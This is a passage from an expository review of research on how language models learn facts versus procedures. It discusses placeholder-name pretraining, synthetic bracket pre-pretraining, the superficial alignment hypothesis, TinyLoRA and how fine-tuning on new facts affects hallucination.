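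Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, with 135 million to three billion weights. Within each pair, the architecture, amount of data and training settings were the same, but one model trained on the original text and the other on the version with placeholders. Most pairs trained on 2.5 billion tokens of news and Wikipedia, and two pairs with 1.7 billion weights trained on 10 and 20 billion tokens from a broader mixture. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training examples. For the placeholder models, they also replaced the names in these examples and in the test questions, then put the names back into the answers.

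These are the accuracies of the largest pair, in percent:

| Test | Original text | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about named things (LAMA), closed-book | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), closed-book | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with a text that contains the answer | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| SQuAD, with the passage | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 40.8 | 45.5 |
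| Yes/no questions that take several steps (StrategyQA) | 65.0 | 69.7 |
| How to do physical tasks (PIQA) | 72.3 | 78.5 |

Closed-book recall almost disappeared, and everything else improved by three to six points. The improvement was larger when the models were given search results. For each question in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Cohen and colleagues gave the models five Wikipedia passages retrieved with BM25. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens of original text scored 35.7, and its counterpart trained on text with placeholders scored 44.9. On trivia questions, the scores were 52.8 and 63.4.

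General language ability did not decline overall either. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language understanding tests, the average for a one-billion-weight model rose from 64.4 to 65.8. The placeholder model's score dropped by more than a fraction of a point on only one of the seven tests, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Cohen and colleagues checked whether any damage to the text would have the same effect. Replacing random tokens at the same rate raised the average score on questions with supplied text from 43.1 to 44.0, compared with 48.1 for the placeholders. Swapping names for other random names of the same type raised the Natural Questions score to only 38.1. The benefit therefore seems to require consistent placeholders. This makes sense because remembering other documents doesn't help the model predict which placeholder comes next. It has to look back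 at who has already appeared in the current document, and finding an answer in a passage also requires looking back at the text.

### Problems with the closed-book test

No model could recall the answer to a question such as "Where was PERSON74 born?" The problem affects even models that have read the real names. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, received questions with the names removed, and in some cases the right answer became impossible to identify. The near-zero scores alone therefore don't show what the placeholder models had stored.

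One of the ablations has the same weakness, although it looks like better evidence. When Cohen and colleagues replaced half of the names in the training text, closed-book accuracy fell from 34.1 to 20.9 percent, and when they replaced three quarters, it fell to 9.0 percent. Recall may decline steadily as names disappear from the training data, but changes to the questions could also explain the drop. If they replaced the same share of names in the questions, and each question depends on one name, accuracy would fall to about 17 and 8.5 percent, close to the measured results, even if recall had not changed.

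In another ablation, Cohen and colleagues took a model trained on original text and continued its training on text with placeholders. It still answered 28.5 percent of the closed-book questions, which probably did use real names, since it could hardly have answered them otherwise. So a model that has already learned facts keeps most of them through further training in which they never appear.

A model clearly can't recall facts about names it has never read. The model lost little else, which is more informative, but the main question is how much factual content the placeholders removed.

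### What the placeholders leave in

Cohen and colleagues kept all numbers and dates because they thought the text would be hard to understand without them. They also kept facts about things without proper names, so the placeholder models could still learn that gold is a metal, that maggots turn into flies and that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius. These are also factual content by the definition used here, and questions about everyday knowledge and physical tasks depend on facts of this kind. The better scores on those tests therefore show only that reasoning survives without most facts about particular people, places and organisations.

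Cohen and colleagues checked 50 documents by hand and estimated that the program had missed about 13 percent of the names. They think most of these were rare. Descriptions such as "the 44th President" also stayed in.

The fine-tuning makes it harder to say what the models learned in pretraining, because each model saw training examples for every benchmark and may have learned the tasks from them. Both models in a pair saw the same number of examples, so the difference between the two must still come from the placeholders, but not necessarily from their use in pretraining. A placeholder stands out in a passage and is easier to copy correctly than a long name, which could raise scores on any test where the answer is a name. Cohen and colleagues also tested a placeholder model on text with the real names left in. Accuracy at checking claims against evidence fell from 93.8 to 89.6 percent, and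 commonsense scores hardly changed. But none of the five benchmarks in that comparison requires the model to write out a name. The comparison also reports a score of 69.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, while no model scores above 48.3 percent in the main results, so it must have used a different model or setup.

Finally, none of the tests involves calculation. Every worked sum in the placeholder model's training data would still have its numbers intact, so the model should do arithmetic as well as its counterpart. This would be easy to test and would connect the experiment directly to the sums and slopes that Ruis and colleagues traced.

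### Starting with brackets

Jiang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, adding procedures without facts. They trained models on algorithm-generated strings, which they call "procedural data", before training them on ordinary data.

One kind of string consists of balanced brackets, such as ([{}]). After the first three brackets, the model can't know whether another one will open. But if a bracket closes, it has to be }, because the most recent open bracket is {. If the next bracket also closes, it has to be ]. To predict closing brackets, the model must therefore keep track of which brackets are still open and find the most recent one, which may be many positions back, and knowing facts doesn't help it do this.

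Jiang and colleagues tested what a tiny two-layer model learns from pretraining on strings of brackets. They gave the model a list of 30 markers, each followed by a value, then repeated one marker and asked for its value. A model trained only on this task reached 11 percent accuracy, while one first trained on strings with four types of nested bracket reached 98 percent. Pretraining on brackets that closed in any order raised accuracy to 19 percent at most, and pretraining on strings with their symbols shuffled gave no benefit, so the nesting matters.

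The skill is also narrow. The same bracket training lowered accuracy on one form of addition from 76 to 36 percent, while training on strings from a cellular automaton raised it to 91 percent. This fits the study by Ruis and colleagues, which found a lack of transfer between slopes and linear equations.

### Reaching the same loss with less text

For ordinary pretraining data, Jiang and colleagues used three other kinds of string, which had worked best in earlier trials. Each starts with one or two lists of random symbols and ends with the result of sorting the list, removing its duplicates, or merging the two lists without duplicates. For example, a string for removing duplicates could start with 1 2 2 and end with 1 2.

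They first trained a model with 124 million weights on 2.1 million tokens of such strings, equal to 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the ordinary data that followed. The model then needed 55 percent as much web text, or 67 percent as much code, to reach the same loss as a model trained without the strings. For a dataset of mathematics problems, it needed 86 percent as much data, after training on 10.4 million tokens of strings, equal to about 0.6 percent of the full dataset.

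The saving was smallest in mathematics, where one might expect the largest if the strings worked by teaching procedures. Mathematics problems may already teach much of what the strings do. The amount of data could also matter, because the full mathematics dataset had 1.6 billion tokens and the web text only 655 million, and a head start matters less in a longer run. In line with this, the savings shrank when Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on about ten times as much web text and code. That model needed 66 percent of the web text and 75 percent of the code.

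The researchers tested which layers were responsible for the benefit by keeping either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers from the first stage and resetting the rest to random values. The attention layers were more useful for Java code without comments, and the feed-forward layers were more useful for web text. Keeping only the feed-forward layers reduced the web text required to 42 percent, a larger reduction than keeping both kinds of layers. Code with comments and mathematics problems in words benefited most when both were kept.

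Training on strings without any facts improved the feed-forward layers for the kind of text that contains the most facts. This result doesn't fit a simple division with procedures in the attention layers and facts in the feed-forward layers. Jiang and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Whether the head start is real

Other researchers have since disagreed about whether this kind of training is worth doing. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on 164 million tokens from cellular automata whose rules were small random neural networks. They reported that this improved language modelling by up to 6 percent. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), including Ruis, repeated one of these experiments and found a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token).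 When they changed the size of the random numbers used to initialise the token embeddings, the model without synthetic training improved by 9 percent and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared.

Jiang and colleagues had considered a similar explanation. After the first stage, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and most of the benefit on algorithmic tasks vanished. The arrangement therefore matters for those tasks, but the test doesn't rule out the problem that Stern and colleagues found, which is that the comparison model trained on web text could have started from better random weights.

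Stern and colleagues found that, with well-chosen starting weights, training first on brackets and cellular automata still helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text followed, but the benefit was gone by one billion. When they held total computation fixed, training on ordinary text instead always made the model at least as good at predicting text, even if it had to read the same 100 million tokens repeatedly.

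Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained models with up to seven billion weights on as many as 100 billion tokens and compared benchmark scores rather than loss. In models with three billion weights, training on brackets first raised the average score by 1.3 points, while the same number of extra steps on ordinary text made almost no difference. The benefit remained after 100 billion tokens, and in the largest model it averaged 0.6 points. Most of these results come from single runs, and Stern and colleagues point out that the starting weights were again not varied, so the dispute isn't settled.

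Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that training on brackets improved models' ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text, in all 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Scores on a grammar test rose and fell without a clear pattern, although earlier researchers had thought the brackets taught grammar. The improvement in repeating nouns agrees with the marker test by Jiang and colleagues. Placeholders seem to teach a similar skill. In both cases, the model learns to find something earlier in the text and use it.

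Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on strings with duplicates removed lowered the average score by 7.2 points, which directly conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' result. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this task only requires a record of which symbols have appeared, not where. That would explain a lack of benefit but not such a large loss. The amount of training may be a better explanation, because Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion tokens of strings, hundreds of times as many as Jiang and colleagues, who had found that too much training on this task makes it less useful.

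Stern and colleagues also checked whether models keep what they learn from the strings. The models got worse at predicting brackets and cellular automata as soon as training switched to ordinary text. The same happened with computer code, although many of its words still appeared in the text. When strings or code made up 5 percent of every batch throughout training, the models kept getting better at predicting them, but this did not clearly help with ordinary text. A model could lose the ability to predict brackets and still keep a more general tendency to use earlier text. But the result gives no reason to think that procedures last longer than facts once they are no longer needed to predict the training data.

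### Editing facts in the middle of training

Training on placeholders removes names everywhere. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made much smaller changes to the training data of two OLMo 2 models, with one and seven billion weights. The developers had saved each model at many points during training, so the researchers could return to one of these checkpoints, edit the documents that came next and repeat only that part of the run.

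They chose facts such as "The capital city of France is Paris" that the model got right for the first time at the following checkpoint and continued to get right later. In one version, they replaced every document in the batch that mentioned both names (0.5 to 4.7 percent of documents), and in another, every document that mentioned either name (17 to 44 percent). They repeated each run five times because even identical data gave slightly different models.

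Removing the documents with both names made the model less likely to learn the facts. But its accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than it would get by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. Only removing every mention of either name brought accuracy down to that level. Neither removal changed accuracy on other facts much. Moving documents with both names to an earlier batch made the model learn more of the facts early, though not all of them.

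So statements of a fact help a model learn it, and the effect is specific to that fact. The remaining accuracy after their removal could have come from earlier batches, which Nadkarni and colleagues didn't edit, or from documents that mention only one of the names. Their method also can't separate the effect of losing those single mentions from the effect of losing up to 44 percent of the batch, although general damage is unlikely because accuracy on other facts stayed stable.

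The same approach worked for questions that don't reduce to a pair of names. For each science question in the SciQ benchmark, the researchers used BM25 to find the 1,000 most similar documents and replaced them. The smaller model's accuracy on questions it had just learned fell from 90 to 48 percent (guessing would give about 25). In another experiment, they swapped male and female pronouns in documents that mention certain professions. The models became less likely to rule out a developer as the person "she" referred to in a sentence. Editing the documents also changed a general tendency, which is neither a fact nor a procedure.

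All the edits were made early in training, when the models were learning most of these facts, so they can't show how a model already trained on trillions of tokens would respond.

### Facts and patterns in the same sequence

In real text, facts always come in sentences that also have some pattern. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, built an artificial language to vary the two separately. Each sequence has 50 symbols, two of which form a fact, a pair such as (a, b) whose members always go together. The other 48 are filler, generated by a rule that sets the probability of each symbol based on the one before it. A template consists of a filler rule and the two positions where the fact goes. Each of the 100 facts appeared in one to nine of the ten templates. The models were tiny, with four layers.

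In the test, the model received the first half of a sequence, including a, and had to complete it by putting b in the right place and continuing the filler by the right rule. Every model eventually succeeded on combinations of fact and template from the training data. The models took longer to learn the facts when each one appeared in more templates, but the time they took to learn the filler stayed about the same.

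The model had more trouble with new combinations of facts and templates. If the positions differed between templates and each fact had appeared in only one or two of them, the model often failed to recall the fact in a new template, however long it trained. If the positions were always the same, it recalled the fact with only a slight delay. The model's filler also got worse in new combinations as training went on when the filler rules differed and each fact had appeared in few templates. Each fact appeared about equally often in every version of the data, so these failures come from a lack of variety, not of repetition. Greater variety took longer to help, so facts in a moderate number of templates did best after 3,000 training steps, but those in many templates had caught up after 16,000.

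This matters for the definition of procedural knowledge as something that transfers to new cases, because in this artificial language, whether a pattern or a fact transferred depended as much on the data as on which of the two it was. A model that has seen a method used with only one kind of subject may learn the method as specific to that subject.

Behnia and colleagues also found that increasing the number of facts from ten to 100 slightly slowed the learning of the filler, and that more complicated filler slowed the learning of facts. The models learned where a fact goes before they learned which fact it was, much as a model in the library example would first learn to reply with a year. But this order could come entirely from frequency, because each template accounts for about a tenth of the sequences and each fact for only a hundredth.

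### Separate in part, but on no common scale

These experiments show that changing the training data can affect factual recall partly independently of other abilities. Replacing names in the data removes a model's recall of facts about the named entities but leaves its reading and commonsense scores intact. A model can learn to look things up in its input by training on strings that contain no facts. Editing the documents about one fact changes the model's recall of that fact and few others.

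The separation between procedure and fact isn't complete. In the three-billion-weight models of Yamaguchi and colleagues, training on brackets first also raised scores on science questions by 1.3 points, although the brackets contain no scientific facts. The models may have become better at reading the questions or at learning facts from the later training text.

The experiments also can't show that models learn procedures more strongly than facts. Cohen and colleagues removed facts from nearly every document, while Jiang and colleagues added strings that made up a fraction of a percent of the data, and the two effects can't be measured in a common unit. None of these researchers removed a procedure from a natural corpus while leaving the facts in place.

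The method of Nadkarni and colleagues would suit that experiment. One could find the checkpoint at which OLMo first calculates slopes reliably, replace the documents in the preceding batch that show how to do it, and repeat that part of training. Doing the same for facts that appear in an equal number of documents would show whether the replacement impairs slope calculation or factual recall more. If the model still learned to calculate slopes but didn't learn the facts, one would have to check that it hadn't learned the calculation from related material, such as code for drawing lines, which a search for the word "slope" would miss.

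## What fine-tuning teaches and what it fails to teach

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text. If the model starts doing a kind of task after a few thousand examples, the examples may have taught it the task, or it may already have been able to do the task and learned only when to do it and in what form. Most of the evidence on reasoning suggests the ability was already there, which matters a lot for the comparison with facts.

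### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a competitive assistant, LIMA, by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then teaches it which formats to use with people.

Critics found results that seemed to contradict it. Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024, and Lambert in 2025, objected that models often keep improving with much more fine-tuning than the hypothesis would suggest. Chen and colleagues trained only a model's output layer and found that this wasn't enough for reasoning tasks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined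 "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". They propose to measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and P is a program that can use those weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a finished adapter, all of which count towards its length. Prompts and examples are compressed using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well adds little to the length. If a short program reaches the target score, most of what the task requires must already be in the weights.

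The programs were very short. The pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. The same number of bits could record the opening years of about 570 libraries, if each opened within a known 200-year period. The shortest programs on the curve were mostly prompts with a few examples, which don't change the weights. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

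The best GSM8K score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from Olmo 3 7B was 67.6 percent with pretrained weights and 1.1 percent with random weights, so the short programs didn't contain the mathematics.

The critics are still partly right. SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. Its developers' post-training raised the best score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, although their data included GSM8K's training problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial, so their version of the hypothesis is hard to refute, even though it is easy to measure.

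None of the three main tasks tests closed-book recall, where the result would probably be different. A single prompt can elicit the same method for every problem in GSM8K, but a program that supplies unrelated facts the model doesn't know must get longer with each one.

### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that makes an even smaller change to a model. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for a model with eight billion weights has about three million trained numbers. TinyLoRA first finds the main directions in each of the model's weight matrices. Fixed random matrices then recombine these directions, and training adjusts only how much of each recombination to add. Because layers can share trained numbers, the whole update can shrink to 13 numbers, or 26 bytes.

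Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training makes those with the right final answer more likely. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent when they trained 13 weights and to 95 percent when they trained 120. Fine-tuning the same numbers of weights on worked solutions reached 83 and 84 percent. They suggest that reinforcement learning did better because fine-tuning on worked solutions makes the model fit every token, including incidental wording, whereas a reward carries at most one bit and depends only on whether the answer is right.

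The 26 bytes could store the opening years of about 27 libraries, which is hardly enough space for a method of solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the required knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, for example towards longer answers. Some of the gain may be even more superficial. In another comparison, which takes its baselines from an earlier study, the same model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning, instead of 76. If a different test setup can raise the score by 12 points, much of the 15-point gain could come from giving answers in the expected form.

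The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Across six maths benchmarks, training only 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2 percent. The 13-parameter update therefore gave about two thirds of the full improvement.

How well this works depends on the model. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case the update could be activating memories of particular problems as well as general methods. They also tested only mathematics, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

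### Keeping the form and spoiling the content

Another way to find out what a model takes from worked solutions is to damage them and see what it still learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions to maths problems, written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. These solutions try an approach, check it, and go back if it fails. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 54.2 to 66.3 percent. (The paper's table gives the starting average as 56.7, but the four scores in it average 54.2.)

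They then spoiled the solutions in several ways and trained a new model on each version. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Damage to the solutions | About 70% damaged | All damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the solutions matters and their content hardly does. The results in the middle column support this. A model trained on solutions with 70 percent of the digits replaced kept about two thirds of its gain, even though those solutions contained nonsense such as 1 + 1 = 3. With 67 percent of the steps shuffled, it kept a quarter. Models trained on shuffled steps often opened with "Alternatively" or "Wait" before there was anything to reconsider, and referred to calculations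 they had never made.

The last column tells a different story. Replacing all the digits was far worse than shuffling all the steps, and left the model almost unable to solve anything. The jump from 62.0 to 2.7 makes sense if one works out what the damaged text teaches. Suppose that each digit has a 70 percent chance of replacement by a random digit from 0 to 9. The right digit then still appears with probability

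$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. A model that learned these probabilities exactly and always wrote the likeliest digit would still write the right one. If every digit is random, all ten have a probability of 0.1, and the training text no longer favours the right one at all. So the experiment with 70 percent damage doesn't show that numbers are unimportant, because much of the information about them survives.

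Qwen could presumably calculate before this training, so the solutions didn't need to teach it arithmetic. They only had to avoid training it to treat digits as random. If so, the result is better evidence of what the model could already do than of what kinds of content training conveys.

Two milder kinds of damage had little effect. Training only on solutions with wrong final answers gave 63.1 percent accuracy, and removing all phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again" gave 63.0 percent. Kou and colleagues had found such words among the most influential tokens, so influential tokens aren't always necessary. The differences are small enough to be partly noise. Removing 20 percent of the phrases lowered accuracy more than removing half, and in AIME 2024, one of the four tests, a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

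Fine-tuning on good content in the wrong form can lower a model's accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a model on conventional short solutions, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 84.8 to 70.4 percent. Training the same original model on the long solutions instead raised its accuracy to 89.2 percent, and its average answer on that test grew from about 700 tokens to about 4,000. Longer answers alone were not enough to improve accuracy. Models trained on steps from other solutions also wrote at length, but they scored lower than before training.

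### New facts among the fine-tuning examples

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already has, it should be less effective at teaching facts the model has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first checked which facts the model could already recall. For each question, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, they collected 170 answers using ten different prompts with four examples each. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and highly known if its most likely answer was right with every prompt. About 36 percent of the facts were unknown.

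They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned to answer the known ones much sooner. Its accuracy on other questions was best after five to ten passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, but it made more mistakes elsewhere. Over all the mixtures, accuracy in percent on the test questions roughly followed a straight line:

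$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where k is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same for unknown facts. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4.2 points. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent, which is the same amount.

The damage extended to facts the model had known very well. After long training on unknown facts only, it correctly answered 55.8 percent of the test questions on highly known facts, down from 95.6 percent earlier in the same run. The earlier figure was only slightly below the 98.7 percent that resulted from training on highly known facts. Training on unknown facts had already taught the model how to answer such questions before it had learned many of the new answers, as one would expect from the library example.

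Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same order in open models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 percent. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, but stayed high when the researchers left those facts out. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a similar effect with more varied instruction data.

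Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the training with some of the layers frozen:

| Layers trained | Known facts, in training | Unknown facts, in training | Known facts, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts. This makes it less likely that Rosser's adapter in *Gradient Atoms*, which changed only attention layers, absorbed many facts. Attention-only training also improved responses on Alpaca, a general set of instructions. It raised the model's preference rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its response, from 38.8 to 47.2 percent. Training every layer raised the rate to 50.5 percent but damaged factual recall more.

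### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues thought a model trained on unknown facts learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. In support, they found that learning new facts of some types, such as locations, caused mistakes on types that weren't in the training data. The decline in accuracy disappeared when they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know".

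Kaplan and colleagues instead favour the explanation that new facts interfere with old ones stored in a similar way. They taught models invented facts about things with either realistic names or random identifiers. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about random identifiers did almost no damage. If the cause were a habit of guessing, these facts should have been just as harmful. The "I don't know" result also fits the interference explanation, since a model trained to give that reply has no new answers to store.

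*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This also looks more like interference than a habit of guessing.

Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage. They first taught the model the format using known facts, saved a copy, and then trained on all the facts with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. Recall of other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many of the new facts as before. So fine-tuning can teach new facts without most of the errors. But both studies counted a new fact as learned if the model could answer the question it had trained on. They didn't test whether it could use the fact to answer a question in another form.

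### Restating facts until the model learns them

Other researchers have tried to teach models whole collections of documents. They use the same loss but far more text, so some of this work is closer to continued pretraining than to fine-tuning. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) started from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on these texts made it slightly worse at answering questions about them. Training on paraphrases of the texts helped, but with diminishing returns.

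EntiGraph expands a set of documents into a larger training set in two steps. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes new texts about how pairs and triples of them are related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After a model trained on the new text for two passes, its closed-book accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. The original model scored 60.4 percent when a search system supplied the relevant passages. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of new text, so each further gain needed several times as much text.

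Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, used even more text. They had a model generate ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a fact to prior knowledge, and then write new texts using those methods. They tested the results with 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B answered 7 percent correctly before training, 16 percent after training on repeated copies of the relevant articles, 26 percent after paraphrases, and 66 percent after the most successful form of varied study, which matched its score when given the articles. In that version, the model writing the study texts was told what kind of test to expect, and without that information the score was 63 percent.

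In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the variety of the text matters or only its amount. They chose 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and had language models rewrite them as textbook chapters, blog posts and questions with answers. They call these rewrites auxiliary views. In the test closest to real pretraining, they resumed the original training of OLMo-2 7B and added text about the documents at each of 100 steps. The total amount of added text was the same in every version.

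Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents was 34.3 percent before training. It rose to 37.2 percent after training on the original documents, 37.5 percent with paraphrases added, and 42.3 percent with auxiliary views alone. These gains are modest, and a model with one billion weights benefited little from the auxiliary views.

Even the 42.3 percent may not be pure recall. Only a third of the exact answers appear in the auxiliary views, compared with 70 percent in the original documents. When Lee and colleagues instead measured the probability of the exact answer, training on the auxiliary views alone did worse than training on the originals, and combining the auxiliary views with paraphrases did best. A model trained on several explanations of a paper may become better at ruling out wrong options without storing the exact wording of the right one.

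None of these studies measured the smallest amount of text that a fact needs, but dividing the text by the number of questions gives a rough idea of the effort:

| Study | Text about the documents | Questions | Text per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 41 million tokens | 6,435 | 6,400 tokens |
| Yang and colleagues | 455 million tokens, read twice | 4,609 | 99,000 tokens, read twice |
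| Lin and colleagues | 4 billion words | 3,449 | 1.2 million words |

The last two figures overstate how much it takes to teach a single fact, because the documents contain many facts that the questions don't cover. The first figure is closer, since Lee and colleagues wrote questions for most of the informative sentences in their documents, but the improvement was much smaller. *SPA* (2026) reports that five rewrites per passage were too few and that 27 worked better, and its experiments go up to 3,200.

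When Lin and colleagues trained on 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, recall of the original articles fell substantially. They restored recall by using a learning rate 30 times as high and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining data. Fine-tuning may therefore be bad at teaching facts partly because its usual settings make small changes to the weights from a small amount of uniform text.

### Activating a procedure and teaching one

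The models could already solve many of the maths problems before training, whereas researchers chose the facts because the models didn't know them. The difference between 26 bytes for procedures and thousands of tokens for facts therefore doesn't show that procedures are easier to learn.

Gekhman and colleagues treated a fact as known if the model ever produced it in 170 attempts. The same standard could apply to procedures. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

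$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. Training could therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds just by making its better attempts more likely. Li and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did about as well in one attempt as the original models did in 2 to 16 attempts with a checker picking out the correct one. This is good evidence that the training activated an ability the original models already had.

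Fine-tuning can activate facts just as easily as procedures, so quick improvement isn't unique to procedures. Gekhman and colleagues tested facts that the model got right with some prompts but not with others. Accuracy on these facts was 69.9 percent after fine-tuning on others of the same kind, compared with 60.1 percent after fine-tuning on highly known facts. None of the tested facts was in the fine-tuning data, so the model had become better at retrieving what it had already stored. Gekhman and colleagues see this as evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format.

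In these studies, models learn quickly when they already have the material, and whether it is a procedure or a fact may matter much less. Separating the two effects would require comparing new facts with new procedures, but it is hard to find a procedure that is new to a large model. The invented sorting rules that Yu and colleagues taught to Qwen3.5-4B were new, but they relied on familiar ideas such as whether a vehicle has stalled. Such rules may be easy to learn because the model only has to combine things it can already do. Procedures also transfer to new cases, which makes them more useful than facts but doesn't make them easier to learn.

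Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether fine-tuning can supply missing procedures when they trained weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10 percent of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, even with eight attempts at each. Fine-tuning it on long, correct solutions improved its results only marginally, and Gemma2-27B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed a similar pattern. The worked procedures therefore did little to supply an ability that the models largely lacked. However, these models may differ from Qwen2.5-32B in other important ways, and nobody gave them hundreds of restatements of each method, as Lin and colleagues did with facts.

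## How many exposures and parameters facts and procedures need

To say that a model learns procedures more readily than facts, one has to measure how many exposures or parameters each needs. Exposures are the times something appears in the training data, and parameters are the model's weights. Researchers have measured both for facts. They know much less about what procedures need, and studies of arithmetic suggest that the numbers aren't always low.

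### The cost of storing a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a person's date and city of birth, university, field of study, employer and city of work. Allen-Zhu and Li drew these details at random, so a model can't work them out and has to store them. (The exception is the city of work, which follows from the employer.)

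Random details make it possible to count the information exactly. Choosing one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and choosing one of 67,200 birth dates takes 16. All of a person's details, including gender, come to 47.6 bits. For a model with P parameters trained on N people, the number of bits stored per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}\right)$$

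Here N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses on the names and the details. A model that has learned everything has zero loss on the details and scores the full 47.6 bits per person. A model that guesses evenly among the combinations has a loss of log S₀ and scores zero bits for the details.

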